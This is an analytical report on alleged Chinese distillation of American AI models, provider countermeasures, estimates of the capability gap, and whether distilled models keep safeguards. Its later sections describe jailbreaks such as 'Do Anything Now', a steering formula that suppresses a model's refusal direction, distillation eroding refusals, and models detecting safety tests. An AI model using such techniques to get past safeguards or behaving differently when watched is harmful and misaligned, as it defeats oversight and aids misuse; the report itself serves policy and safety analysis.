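Each of the 4,000 users sent only about two such requests a day, while the accounts in Alibaba's alleged campaign against Claude averaged about 850 exchanges a day at their peak. A simple volume limit that caught those accounts would have missed these users, so OpenAI had to recognise the kind of request or notice what thousands of low-volume accounts had in common.

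The amount of text involved was small compared with the Claude campaigns. Even if every day from 1 to 28 July had been as busy as 24 and 25 July, the total would be 224,000 requests, about 1% of the 23 million Claude exchanges that Anthropic tied to Moonshot in September. However, the two figures count different things, because OpenAI's covers only attempts to extract reasoning and would leave out a lab that just wanted answers. It's unclear how many of the attempts succeeded. If all 16,000 requests from the two busiest days had each produced 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the operators would have had 160 million tokens, which is too little to transform a large model but enough for a useful set of worked examples.

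Most of this material came too late for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, more than a week before the busiest days. If Moonshot did get the reasoning and train on it, it more likely did so for a later model such as K3.1 Pro. This makes it harder to detect Astra's influence by comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro, because differences between them could also come from training on an older OpenAI model's reasoning.

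The campaign is evidence that somebody wanted the reasoning of OpenAI's models badly enough to organise thousands of accounts. It can't show that anyone trained on Astra, because it ended 37 days before OpenAI released that model.

### Whom did OpenAI blame?

OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot. It left the rest unattributed and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. Some coverage went further. Ruberry wrote that OpenAI had accused Moonshot itself of wide-scale distillation, and Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, gave the Moonshot-linked group a leading role in the whole operation. OpenAI can't know that this group led the other accounts if it doesn't know whether they were connected.

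Unrelated accounts could have sent similar requests if, for example, a reseller offered extracted reasoning to several labs or word of the method spread among people with no connection to Moonshot. The wider group of accounts could also have been Moonshot's, but better disguised. The public figures don't include the size of the core cluster, so Moonshot's alleged share of the 16,000 requests could be anywhere from a few hundred to most of them.

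Johnson notes that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the attribution. The company told CyberScoop that it was sharing nothing further "for security reasons". The motive is reasonable because an operator who learns which clue exposed an account will remove it next time, but outsiders have only OpenAI's word for the attribution. Anthropic at least named the types of evidence behind its February accusations.

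CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment, and its article carries no reply. Moonshot's denial in July concerned K3 and came before OpenAI's disclosure.

OpenAI had been more cautious in July. Its president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" in a Bloomberg interview hours after the White House accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that Brockman thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs. The September disclosure doesn't settle that question either. OpenAI calls the July activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which describes the requests but not how anyone used the replies.

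### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded publicly to Chinese distillation in February, when, according to the law and policy site Just Security, it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models. On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had banned the offending accounts, improved its controls on sign-ups and infrastructure, expanded its network monitoring, and fixed the flaw that the operators had exploited.

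Bans on their own achieve little against a reseller. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned the accounts behind the campaigns it disclosed in February, others replaced them within hours. Checks at sign-up are more promising against a campaign like July's, because they make it expensive to spread requests thinly across many accounts. Suppose stricter checks add $10 to the cost of opening a working account. If OpenAI bans the account after four requests, the checks add $2.50 to the cost of each request, about five times the 50 cents that 10,000 tokens of output cost at Astra's launch price. If the account survives for a thousand requests, they add only a cent per request. A distiller therefore has a reason to use fewer accounts more heavily, which makes them easier to spot.

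Fixing the flaw should have protected every account at once, including those OpenAI had not identified, but it may have taken longer than the bans. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, after the company had shut the campaign down, so stopping the July operators probably hadn't removed every route to the reasoning. The dates don't show whether any such route still worked when Astra went on sale on 3 September.

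OpenAI also said that other companies' models had the same weakness, and shared information about the incident with groups including the Frontier Model Forum. These warnings may have done more to limit distillation than any of the bans. If OpenAI had fixed its own models and kept quiet, anyone who knew the method could have tried it on a competitor's. Anthropic's October restrictions on who can use Claude's protected reasoning address a related problem, although neither company has said that OpenAI's warning prompted them.

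In November, after The Information's October report, OpenAI said in a post titled *Combatting adversarial distillation* that it had reduced leaks of its models' reasoning. Like Anthropic's measures, this doesn't stop customers from buying the models' answers, so it would barely affect a lab that wanted only Astra's answers. To stop such a lab, OpenAI would have to find and ban the lab's accounts.

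Meanwhile, OpenAI's models became cheaper to distil even as they improved. At GPT-6.2 Astra's list price, a million exchanges, each with 2,000 input and 10,000 output tokens, cost about $416,000, down from $520,000. The saving probably matters less to a lab than keeping its accounts open.

Providers can also make targeted changes to a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation. eSecurity Planet reports that the US agencies' September advisory recommends this, along with better detection and more sharing of intelligence between companies. A provider might give a suspected account a shorter answer that is correct but teaches a student model less. If the suspicion is mistaken, an honest customer gets a worse product without knowing why. The same advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026),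 says that Chinese companies already check the quality of the replies they collect to detect such countermeasures, and a lab that finds its replies getting worse can move to other accounts.

### The reported move to Gemini

Reuters was the first to report another change of target, on 26 November. Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta as those from OpenAI and Anthropic became harder to copy, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of the Reuters article, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. A person familiar with Moonshot said that safeguards had slowed the company down and that new releases from Google and Meta offered good alternatives. None of the three companies immediately answered Reuters' questions.

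About a week later, The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers were "rushing" to extract capabilities from Google's latest models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Neon. Citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, it said this came after Anthropic and OpenAI had cracked down in recent months. Faisal (2026), in *Chinese AI Firms Are Now Distilling Google's Gemini 4*, adds that Google DeepMind had noticed a sharp rise in unusual demand for the models, with request patterns that closely matched distillation by Chinese companies.

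Google DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures, according to two people familiar with its internal discussions. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) cites The Information's article for this. Google had not commented publicly. Faisal also says the Chinese companies had not been named, so the article doesn't corroborate Reuters' claim about Moonshot in particular.

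AIAIAI.FYI labels the story a rumour from a credible outlet, which seems about right. It is still somewhat better supported than the October report on Astra. Two news organisations described the same shift within about a week, and some of the sources appear to have been inside Google, where staff can see the traffic. But the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, and neither article gives the number of exchanges.

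Google had complained of distillation by February, and the September advisory already listed Gemini among the models that Chinese companies had distilled. The new claim is that Gemini had become the top target. Any popular release brings a surge of requests, so the rise in demand is weak evidence of distillation without the match in request patterns.

### Do defences reduce distillation or just move it?

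A fall in one company's figures doesn't show how much distillation has fallen overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese labs collected 10 million exchanges a month from Claude and 2 million from Gemini. If Anthropic's defences cut the Claude figure to 1 million and the labs raised the Gemini figure to 9 million, Anthropic would correctly report a 90% fall, but the total would have fallen only 17%, from 12 million to 10 million.

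Labs are well prepared to switch between American models. According to the advisory, they deliberately spread their work over several providers and platforms, try to take the best abilities of each model, and use software that automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. They therefore already have much of what they would need to switch models. But a different route may only mean a different account or cloud service for the same model, so this doesn't prove that a lab can quickly replace Claude with Gemini. Uren (2026) had taken the pessimistic view by July, in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, before Anthropic's new limits or OpenAI's disclosure.

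On balance, the timing of the labs' reported moves from Claude to Astra to Gemini suggests that Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences were having an effect. The labs may instead have been switching to each new model as it appeared, but that explanation is weaker for the move to Google than for the move to Astra. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was better and cheaper than the model the labs had reportedly relied on, so labs that only wanted the newest strong model had good reason to stay with OpenAI. Nine days later Reuters reported that Moonshot was moving to Google and Meta. Moonshot may have started the move before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, and it may have preferred Gemini for other reasons.

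Safeguards can also delay a lab that switches to other teachers. The person familiar with Moonshot said the company had found substitutes but still lost time. Reuters reported a similar delay at Z.ai, which missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters. One of Reuters' two sources partly blamed tougher safeguards against distillation. We would expect some delay, since a lab has to test each new teacher's outputs afresh.

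These claims deserve some caution because anonymous insiders may prefer to blame American safeguards for a delay that has other causes. But the Moonshot source's account is awkward for the company, because saying that safeguards against distillation slowed its work implies that it distills.

A shortage of computing power makes the effect harder to measure. Since 19 November, data centres outside the United States have needed a licence to supply Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing power. Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing abroad for training. Constantin reports that if Moonshot lost that access entirely, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would push Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. That estimate concerns chips, not distillation. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*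 (Ahmed, 2026) lists the distillation crackdown, export controls and the state of China's own chip technology as reasons why Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. If they do, it will be hard to tell how much of the gap each one caused.

An AI company has less reason to defend its models alone if even some of the distillation moves to a rival's models, because its main worry is the competing product that a lab builds with the answers. If Moonshot can train an equally good programming model on Gemini's outputs, Anthropic loses the same customers as it would if Moonshot had used Anthropic's own models, and it has also paid for its defences and turned away revenue. Anthropic's defences therefore become more valuable once Google has comparable ones.

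Google's next measures therefore matter more than further ones by OpenAI or Anthropic. If Google also closes off Gemini, a lab would have to settle for Meta's models, older models or open-weight ones. Nobody can cut a lab off from an open-weight model, and the lab can read all of the model's reasoning. Open-weight models would help a weak developer more than Moonshot, because Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro is already among the strongest of them and few others would be better teachers.

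The companies could pool their records to find out how much distillation has moved from one company's models to another's rather than stopped. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would each count the exchanges they attribute to a given lab over the same weeks, using the same rules, and add up the results. If the total fell after October while Gemini's share rose, the defences would have reduced distillation as well as moved it. The total would still leave out exchanges the companies failed to detect, and labs that have just lost thousands of accounts are likely to hide more carefully.

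## How much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation?

Distillation has probably helped Chinese developers catch up sooner, but there is little evidence that it is the main cause of their progress. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of its share. The developers have mostly not said what they trained on. American companies can count suspicious requests, but they can't measure how much the answers improved a finished model.

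Reuters reported two positions in November that may be closer than they sound. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this and called distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave a figure. Both statements would be true if, for example, distillation accounted for 30% of the catching up and each of the other four factors for 17.5%.

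It makes more sense to ask how much later Kimi K3 would have appeared if Moonshot had never used an American model's outputs than to ask what percentage of progress came from distillation, because the factors behind that progress depend on one another. For example, a million of Claude's answers help a lab with a weak pre-trained model much less than a lab with a strong one.

### What could the reported exchanges have taught?

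Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3, estimated how much training data Anthropic's February figures represent. Moonshot and MiniMax together made about 16.4 million exchanges. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, Lambert puts the total at roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's supervised training set had 20 billion, and he thinks a set ten times that size would be very reasonable. The two labs could therefore have collected enough text to improve their post-training meaningfully, but Lambert still wouldn't call distillation a crucial factor in Chinese labs' post-training achievements.

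This token estimate is probably too high for agent work, which both labs wanted, because it may count the same text each time it was re-sent. If each job takes 50 exchanges and leaves a record of 100,000 tokens, 16.4 million exchanges amount to 328,000 jobs and about 33 billion tokens. Claude would have written perhaps 7 billion of those. The records would still be larger than Olmo 3's whole supervised training set.

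Lambert's view of DeepSeek has held up less well. In February the company's 150,000 exchanges looked too few to matter, but Anthropic later attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek's large improvement to V4-Flash came on 31 July. The traffic may have come too late to contribute, and some of it may have been customers' requests that DeepSeek passed on to Claude. Even so, it makes the July update weaker evidence that DeepSeek improves quickly on its own.

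A better argument against distillation as the main cause is that the labs with the most reported exchanges don't have the best models. From May to July, Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot, yet Moonshot made what was probably the strongest Chinese model of the summer. Z.ai (Anthropic uses its former name, Zhipu) averaged about 200,000 exchanges a day during the 17 days that Anthropic counted, an eighth of Alibaba's rate. But CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

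I would not put much weight on this comparison, however.

The counts cover different weeks, only one American model, and only the traffic that Anthropic detected. Z.ai's exchanges date from June and July, and GLM-5.2 was out by then or soon after, so most of those exchanges can't have helped the model. Model size matters too, since K3 has almost twice as many parameters as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

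Most measurements compare a new Chinese model's release date with the date an American model first reached the same score. Raschka did this with the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a common scale over time. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1, was 64 days behind. Customers could use K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's API 12 days before the weights came out, so measured from then, it was 52 days behind.

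The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, shows a larger gap. It estimates a single number for each model's ability from its results on many tests, allowing for the difficulty of each one. The usual formula for this kind of estimate is:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

*C* is the model's ability, and *D* is the test's difficulty, defined as the ability a model needs to score 50%. The slope *a* determines how sharply scores rise with ability. A strong model's high score on an easy test is therefore little help in estimating its ability.

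Estimates of how far Chinese models lag the US frontier depend heavily on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The first index gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short programming problems, which suit K3. On FrontierMath's research mathematics problems, K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

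Estimates for DeepSeek's V4-Pro differ even more. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* put it 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, while CAISI put it about eight months behind on nine tests, including two held-out sets that developers couldn't have trained on. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

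Other measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, a reasonable substitute because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag on cybersecurity at six to seven months.

| Measured by | Model | Tests | Months behind |
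|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 2.2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nine tests, two held out | About 8 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | ECI (preliminary) | 4.4–5.3 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, when its weights came out | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 2.1 |
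| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, 2026 average | ECI | 4 |
| Barry | Best open-weight model | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

Chinese models appear to trail by less on popular public tests than on private or unusual ones. Distillation could produce this pattern, because a lab chooses what to ask the teacher model and may focus on what the popular tests measure. But a lab that never distilled could get the same result by training on tasks similar to those in the tests. Lambert thinks Chinese labs approach benchmarks differently because they need recognition, and that this makes the gap look a bit smaller than it is.

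Backward-looking estimates of the gap can also understate how long Chinese models will take to catch up. Extrapolating the ECI trend for Chinese models, scaling01 expects them to match Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it.

### Did the gap shrink as distillation grew?

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, compared the American and Chinese frontiers at six dates between 2023 and 2025 in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), using approximate values from an Epoch chart. It found that the gap fell from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then rose to about 9 by November 2025. A later comparison scores Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158.

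These dates fit poorly with the US official's view. The gap shrank by 23 points before February 2025, but the American agencies say the campaigns began only in late 2024, and most of the exchanges Anthropic has counted took place in 2026. As reported distillation grew, the gap first widened and then partly closed again. SCSP itself warns that convergence does not establish causation and that benchmark scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

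Distillation that nobody counted may still explain some of the early narrowing. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting its models' hidden reasoning for R1, the model that brought the gap down to three points. Chinese labs also had fewer advanced chips than their American competitors, so the gap might have grown much more after January 2025 without distillation.

Whether Chinese labs have gained ground since then again depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, scaling01 found that they had improved faster than American labs since about August to October 2025. On the ECI, Anthropic was improving by 25 points a year, compared with 16.2 for Z.ai and 13.8 for Moonshot. scaling01 suspects that distillation contributed to the faster progress on the Artificial Analysis index, but also lists luck, the choice of labs and how easy it is to train models for well-known tests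 as possible explanations. Even without distillation, it is also easier for a lab to follow others than to lead.

Some American companies trail Moonshot. Amazon's Ergo lagged by 175 days when its weights came out on 1 December, nearly three times K3.1 Pro's lag in November, although Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses. If Amazon kept to its competitors' terms and Moonshot did not, distillation could explain part of the difference, but it is equally possible that Moonshot is better at training models.

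### What the Chinese labs did themselves

A lab can't learn a model's architecture from the model's answers. K3's method for handling long texts with less computation and V4.1-Flash's use of only half its layers to read input are engineering work that would not have come from any number of exchanges with Claude or Astra. If Moonshot's claim of a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency is right, K3's design helped about as much as a year's growth in a leading lab's training budget would have.

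Reinforcement learning is the other large contribution, because the model learns from its own attempts, which a teacher model can't supply. Lambert judges from Chinese labs' published research that their reinforcement learning systems are excellent, despite the shortage of chips. K3 also matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, which tests whether a model can write the low-level code that makes other models run fast. A lab can use a model with that skill to speed up its own experiments.

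scaling01 is less impressed by the architecture. From a remark by the head of the programming company Cursor, scaling01 infers that Claude Opus 4.8 has around 1.5 trillion parameters, so K3 needed nearly twice as many to beat it on some tests. K3 also used more tokens to reason than American models did.

Some of the progress may come from American chips. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), cites a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. McGuire puts China six to eight months behind and argues that distillation lets a lab skip only part of training, so restrictions on computing power would do more to hold China back. Lambert agrees about chips and describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power. A lab that has money but can't buy enough processors can pay an American company to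 do some of the work on that company's processors. Distillation therefore becomes more valuable as chips become scarcer, which makes its share of the progress even harder to separate out.

### Skills that American companies block

One way to isolate the effect of distillation is to look at skills that American companies block in their models. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced offensive hacking, so a lab distilling Claude would collect few good examples of it. If distillation accounts for much of the lab's progress, its model should be unusually weak at hacking.

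In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave Kimi K3 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models. It never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so on 20 of the flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so their scores reflect abilities that ordinary customers can't use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that the results support the distillation allegations.

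But K3 was also weak at research mathematics, which American companies don't block. A lab could have bought as many proofs from Claude or GPT as it wanted, yet K3 was still at least seven months behind. K3 may therefore have been weak at both hacking and mathematics because Moonshot concentrated on programming and agent work.

K3.1 Pro also improved on a different software security test, scoring 95% in October, up from 58% for K3. American companies restrict much of the security work their models can be used for, so distillation probably doesn't explain the whole jump. However, ordinary programming skill carries over to security, and providers allow some defensive work.

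Barry's figures allow a very rough estimate of how much distillation helps. Open-weight models lag by six to seven months on cybersecurity and by four months overall. If the whole difference arose because American companies block answers about hacking, access to their models' outputs would shorten the lag by two or three months. The true figure could be lower, because developers have other reasons to neglect hacking, or higher, because distilled programming skill also makes a model better at hacking.

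### Can a student pass its teacher?

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on at least one task, building web pages, in tests by the evaluation company Arena. On 35 tests that Moonshot itself chose, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. Those 35 tests included no serious mathematics or cybersecurity.

Like K3.1 Pro's wins over Astra, such results rule out pure imitation of one teacher but not a large contribution from distillation.

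The release dates put a tighter limit on how much K3 could have gained from Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that after the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, an employee, Randy Xian, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. Xian dated Fable's public release to 1 July, but scaling01 puts its launch on 9 June, 37 days before K3's, and Raschka's figures give the same date. Neither period is long enough to pre-train a model of K3's size, so Fable can't explain most of what K3 can do. Moonshot may still have had time for some post-training on Fable's outputs, and it could have used older Claude models for months before Fable came out.

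### Has the gap widened since access became harder?

If distillation is the main reason Chinese models kept up, they should fall behind once their developers lose access to American models. On Raschka's measure, K3.1 Pro's lag grew from 64 days on 4 November to 93 days on 3 December, but only because 29 days passed without a better open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the gap as resetting with every release cycle, so the fair comparison is between models at release.

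By that standard the gap narrowed from 95 days for K3 in July to 64 days for K3.1 Pro in November, even though Anthropic had restricted access to Claude's reasoning in between. This is some evidence that Moonshot didn't depend on Claude. But Moonshot had reportedly switched to Astra, so it may always have had a strong model to distill from.

The next large models from Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai will be a better test, provided Google also makes Gemini harder to distill. If they come out two or three months behind on the same index, distillation probably helped but wasn't essential. A lag close to nine months, the top of Ahmed's range, would fit the official's view much better, but the new limits on renting chips abroad could also cause it.

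The pattern of any decline would help to tell these causes apart. Losing a teacher model should do the most damage to the skills the labs were asking it about, such as programming and tool use. A chip shortage should also weaken broad knowledge, which comes mainly from pre-training, and should hurt a large model like K3 more than a small one like V4.1-Flash.

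## Do distilled models keep the safeguards of the originals?

A distilled model keeps none of the safeguards that run outside the original, such as filters and account checks. It can learn some of the original's refusals, but only if its developer trains it on text that reflects them. Distillation can also weaken refusals that the model being trained already had. Even so, the safety record of Chinese models seems to depend more on what each developer chose to do than on whether it used distillation.

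### The safety argument

American companies try to stop people from using their models to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic argued in its February post that models built through unauthorised distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". Foreign labs could pass the unprotected abilities to armies and surveillance agencies, and publishing the weights would put them beyond any single government's control. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a related warning in August about open-weight models that are nearly as good at hacking as the best available models.

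The argument assumes that the student learns dangerous skills from the teacher but not its restraint. These two claims are in tension, because Claude refuses advanced hacking requests, so a lab that distils it collects few examples of attacks. The lab mostly gets general programming skill, which it can turn into hacking skill with further training.

The claim about publication has stronger support. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026, for Reuters) reports that developers who publish a model lose control over who uses it and are less able to update the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute describes the growing hacking abilities of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

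Anthropic's September threat report describes a case in which monitoring caught misuse that Claude's refusals hadn't stopped. Russian-speaking spies used Claude in an operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, until Anthropic found the activity and disrupted it. If the spies had run a downloaded model on their own computers, no AI company would have seen what they were doing.

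### Which safeguards can pass through text?

A model learns to refuse certain requests during post-training, and this behavior is stored in its weights. Other safeguards are part of the service around the model. Classifiers screen requests and replies, and the provider checks who its customers are and bans some of them.

Hacking shows why a provider wants both. Anthropic notes that many security skills can be used harmlessly or harmfully. The owner of a program and a thief might ask for the same scan in the same words, so the model can't always tell from the request whether it should help. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

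As a hypothetical example, suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a separate filter blocks 90% of the rest, so 1% succeed. A distilled model that learned the refusals perfectly but had no filter would let 10% through. Someone who tried ten different wordings would have a 65% chance of at least one success, compared with about 10% with the filter. An account check might also stop that person before the tenth attempt.

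A distilled model is unlikely to learn the original's refusals anywhere near perfectly. It can learn a refusal like any other reply, but the labs reportedly asked Claude mostly about programming, tool use and data analysis, and such requests seldom call for a refusal. A lab that keeps only correct answers in its training data would probably also discard refusals as failures.

Developers can deliberately pass on safe behaviour through distillation. *ThinkSafe* (2026) took a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it on data from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The model became 25.3% safer, but its reasoning got worse. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that refused almost everything, including nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student learned safer behaviour from it without learning to refuse the harmless instructions.

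Distillation aimed at other skills can weaken a model's safeguards. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, across several model families, distillation on harmless tasks made student models better at those tasks but more likely to comply with harmful requests. The choice of prompt template, the fixed text placed around each request, made this worse. The researchers trained small add-ons to the models rather than all their weights, so the effect may be larger or smaller in a commercial model.

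Results for other kinds of behaviour are mixed. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-trained ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced stereotypes 10.5% of the time, against 4.9% for the ordinary models. But when the prompt contained three examples designed to draw out private information, the distilled models leaked it 50% of the time, against 97% for the ordinary models.

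Even a student with good refusals keeps them only as long as the person running it wants them. A model represents refusal largely as one direction in its internal activity, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) explains. Anyone with the weights can change that activity while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state at some layer, *v* is the refusal direction, and *α* sets the strength of the change. A positive *α* makes the model refuse more, and a negative one suppresses refusals. API customers can't do this because the model runs on the provider's computers.

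For this reason, a developer planning to publish weights has to consider what the model could do without its refusals. OpenAI tested this in 2025 by training its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible. The case for release rested on the model's limited capabilities. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), even the version trained to be dangerous was less capable overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" risk level.

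### How do Chinese models handle harmful requests?

In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated R1 and V3.1) against four American ones. It ran DeepSeek's published weights itself, so the results don't reflect any filters on DeepSeek's own service. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that the DeepSeek models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other prohibited uses in 95 to 100% of tests with publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The American models complied in 5 to 12%. One of them was gpt-oss, whose result suggests that an open-weight model can resist this kind of prompt if its developer trains it to.

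DeepSeek's next generation refused direct requests for dangerous help but was still easy to jailbreak. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, gave V4-Pro dangerous requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. *Security Stress Test* reports that the model refused all of them when asked directly. Three jailbreak methods then succeeded 98 to 100% of the time in every category, and the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming. V4-Pro clearly had refusal training, but its safeguards would hardly slow down a determined user.

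The research group Neo Research tried "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old jailbreak prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training. It worked on V4-Pro but failed on Kimi K2.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Neo Research also found that some models can detect when they are being tested, so good results may overstate how safely they behave with real users.

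In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that the larger Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to exploit software flaws or attack a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed the 32-step network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The American models ran without their safeguards, so the exercise can't show how much safer they would have been in normal use.

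Chinese organisations have found problems too. CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, and the financial technology company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A refusal in the final answer is less useful if the user can read sensitive content in the reasoning.

### GLM-5.3 and hacking skills

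Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the closest case to what Anthropic warned about. Anthropic lists Z.ai among the labs that distilled Claude. The model is very good at hacking, and its weights are public.

In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in the result because it was testing a competitor's product. But CAISI had already rated GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks, so Anthropic isn't the only source of evidence that the model is dangerous.

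However, Z.ai seems to have taught the model much of this skill directly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. This is reinforcement learning, which needs no examples from Claude. Distilled programming skill may have given the model a better start, but Z.ai chose to add hacking practice and publish the weights.

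Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. A downloaded copy keeps the refusal training, but its user can run it without the screening or monitoring. The model's refusals therefore matter most for downloaded copies, and Anthropic found them easy to get around.

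### What did Moonshot remove from Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Moonshot instead tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Before the release, it removed hacking-related material from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general programming ability. Baptista reports that Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

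| Model | Score on Moonshot's own hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Similar version of K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

These figures, which Constantin reported in October, come from a test of exploiting real software flaws. The cuts raised the share of tasks that the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the released model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3. K3.1 Pro's high score on the independent security test also suggests that it is still good at hacking.

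Moonshot's method has one clear advantage over refusals, which is that a jailbreak can't give a model a skill it never learned. Someone with enough computing power could still add the skill by training the published weights on a collection of hacking exercises.

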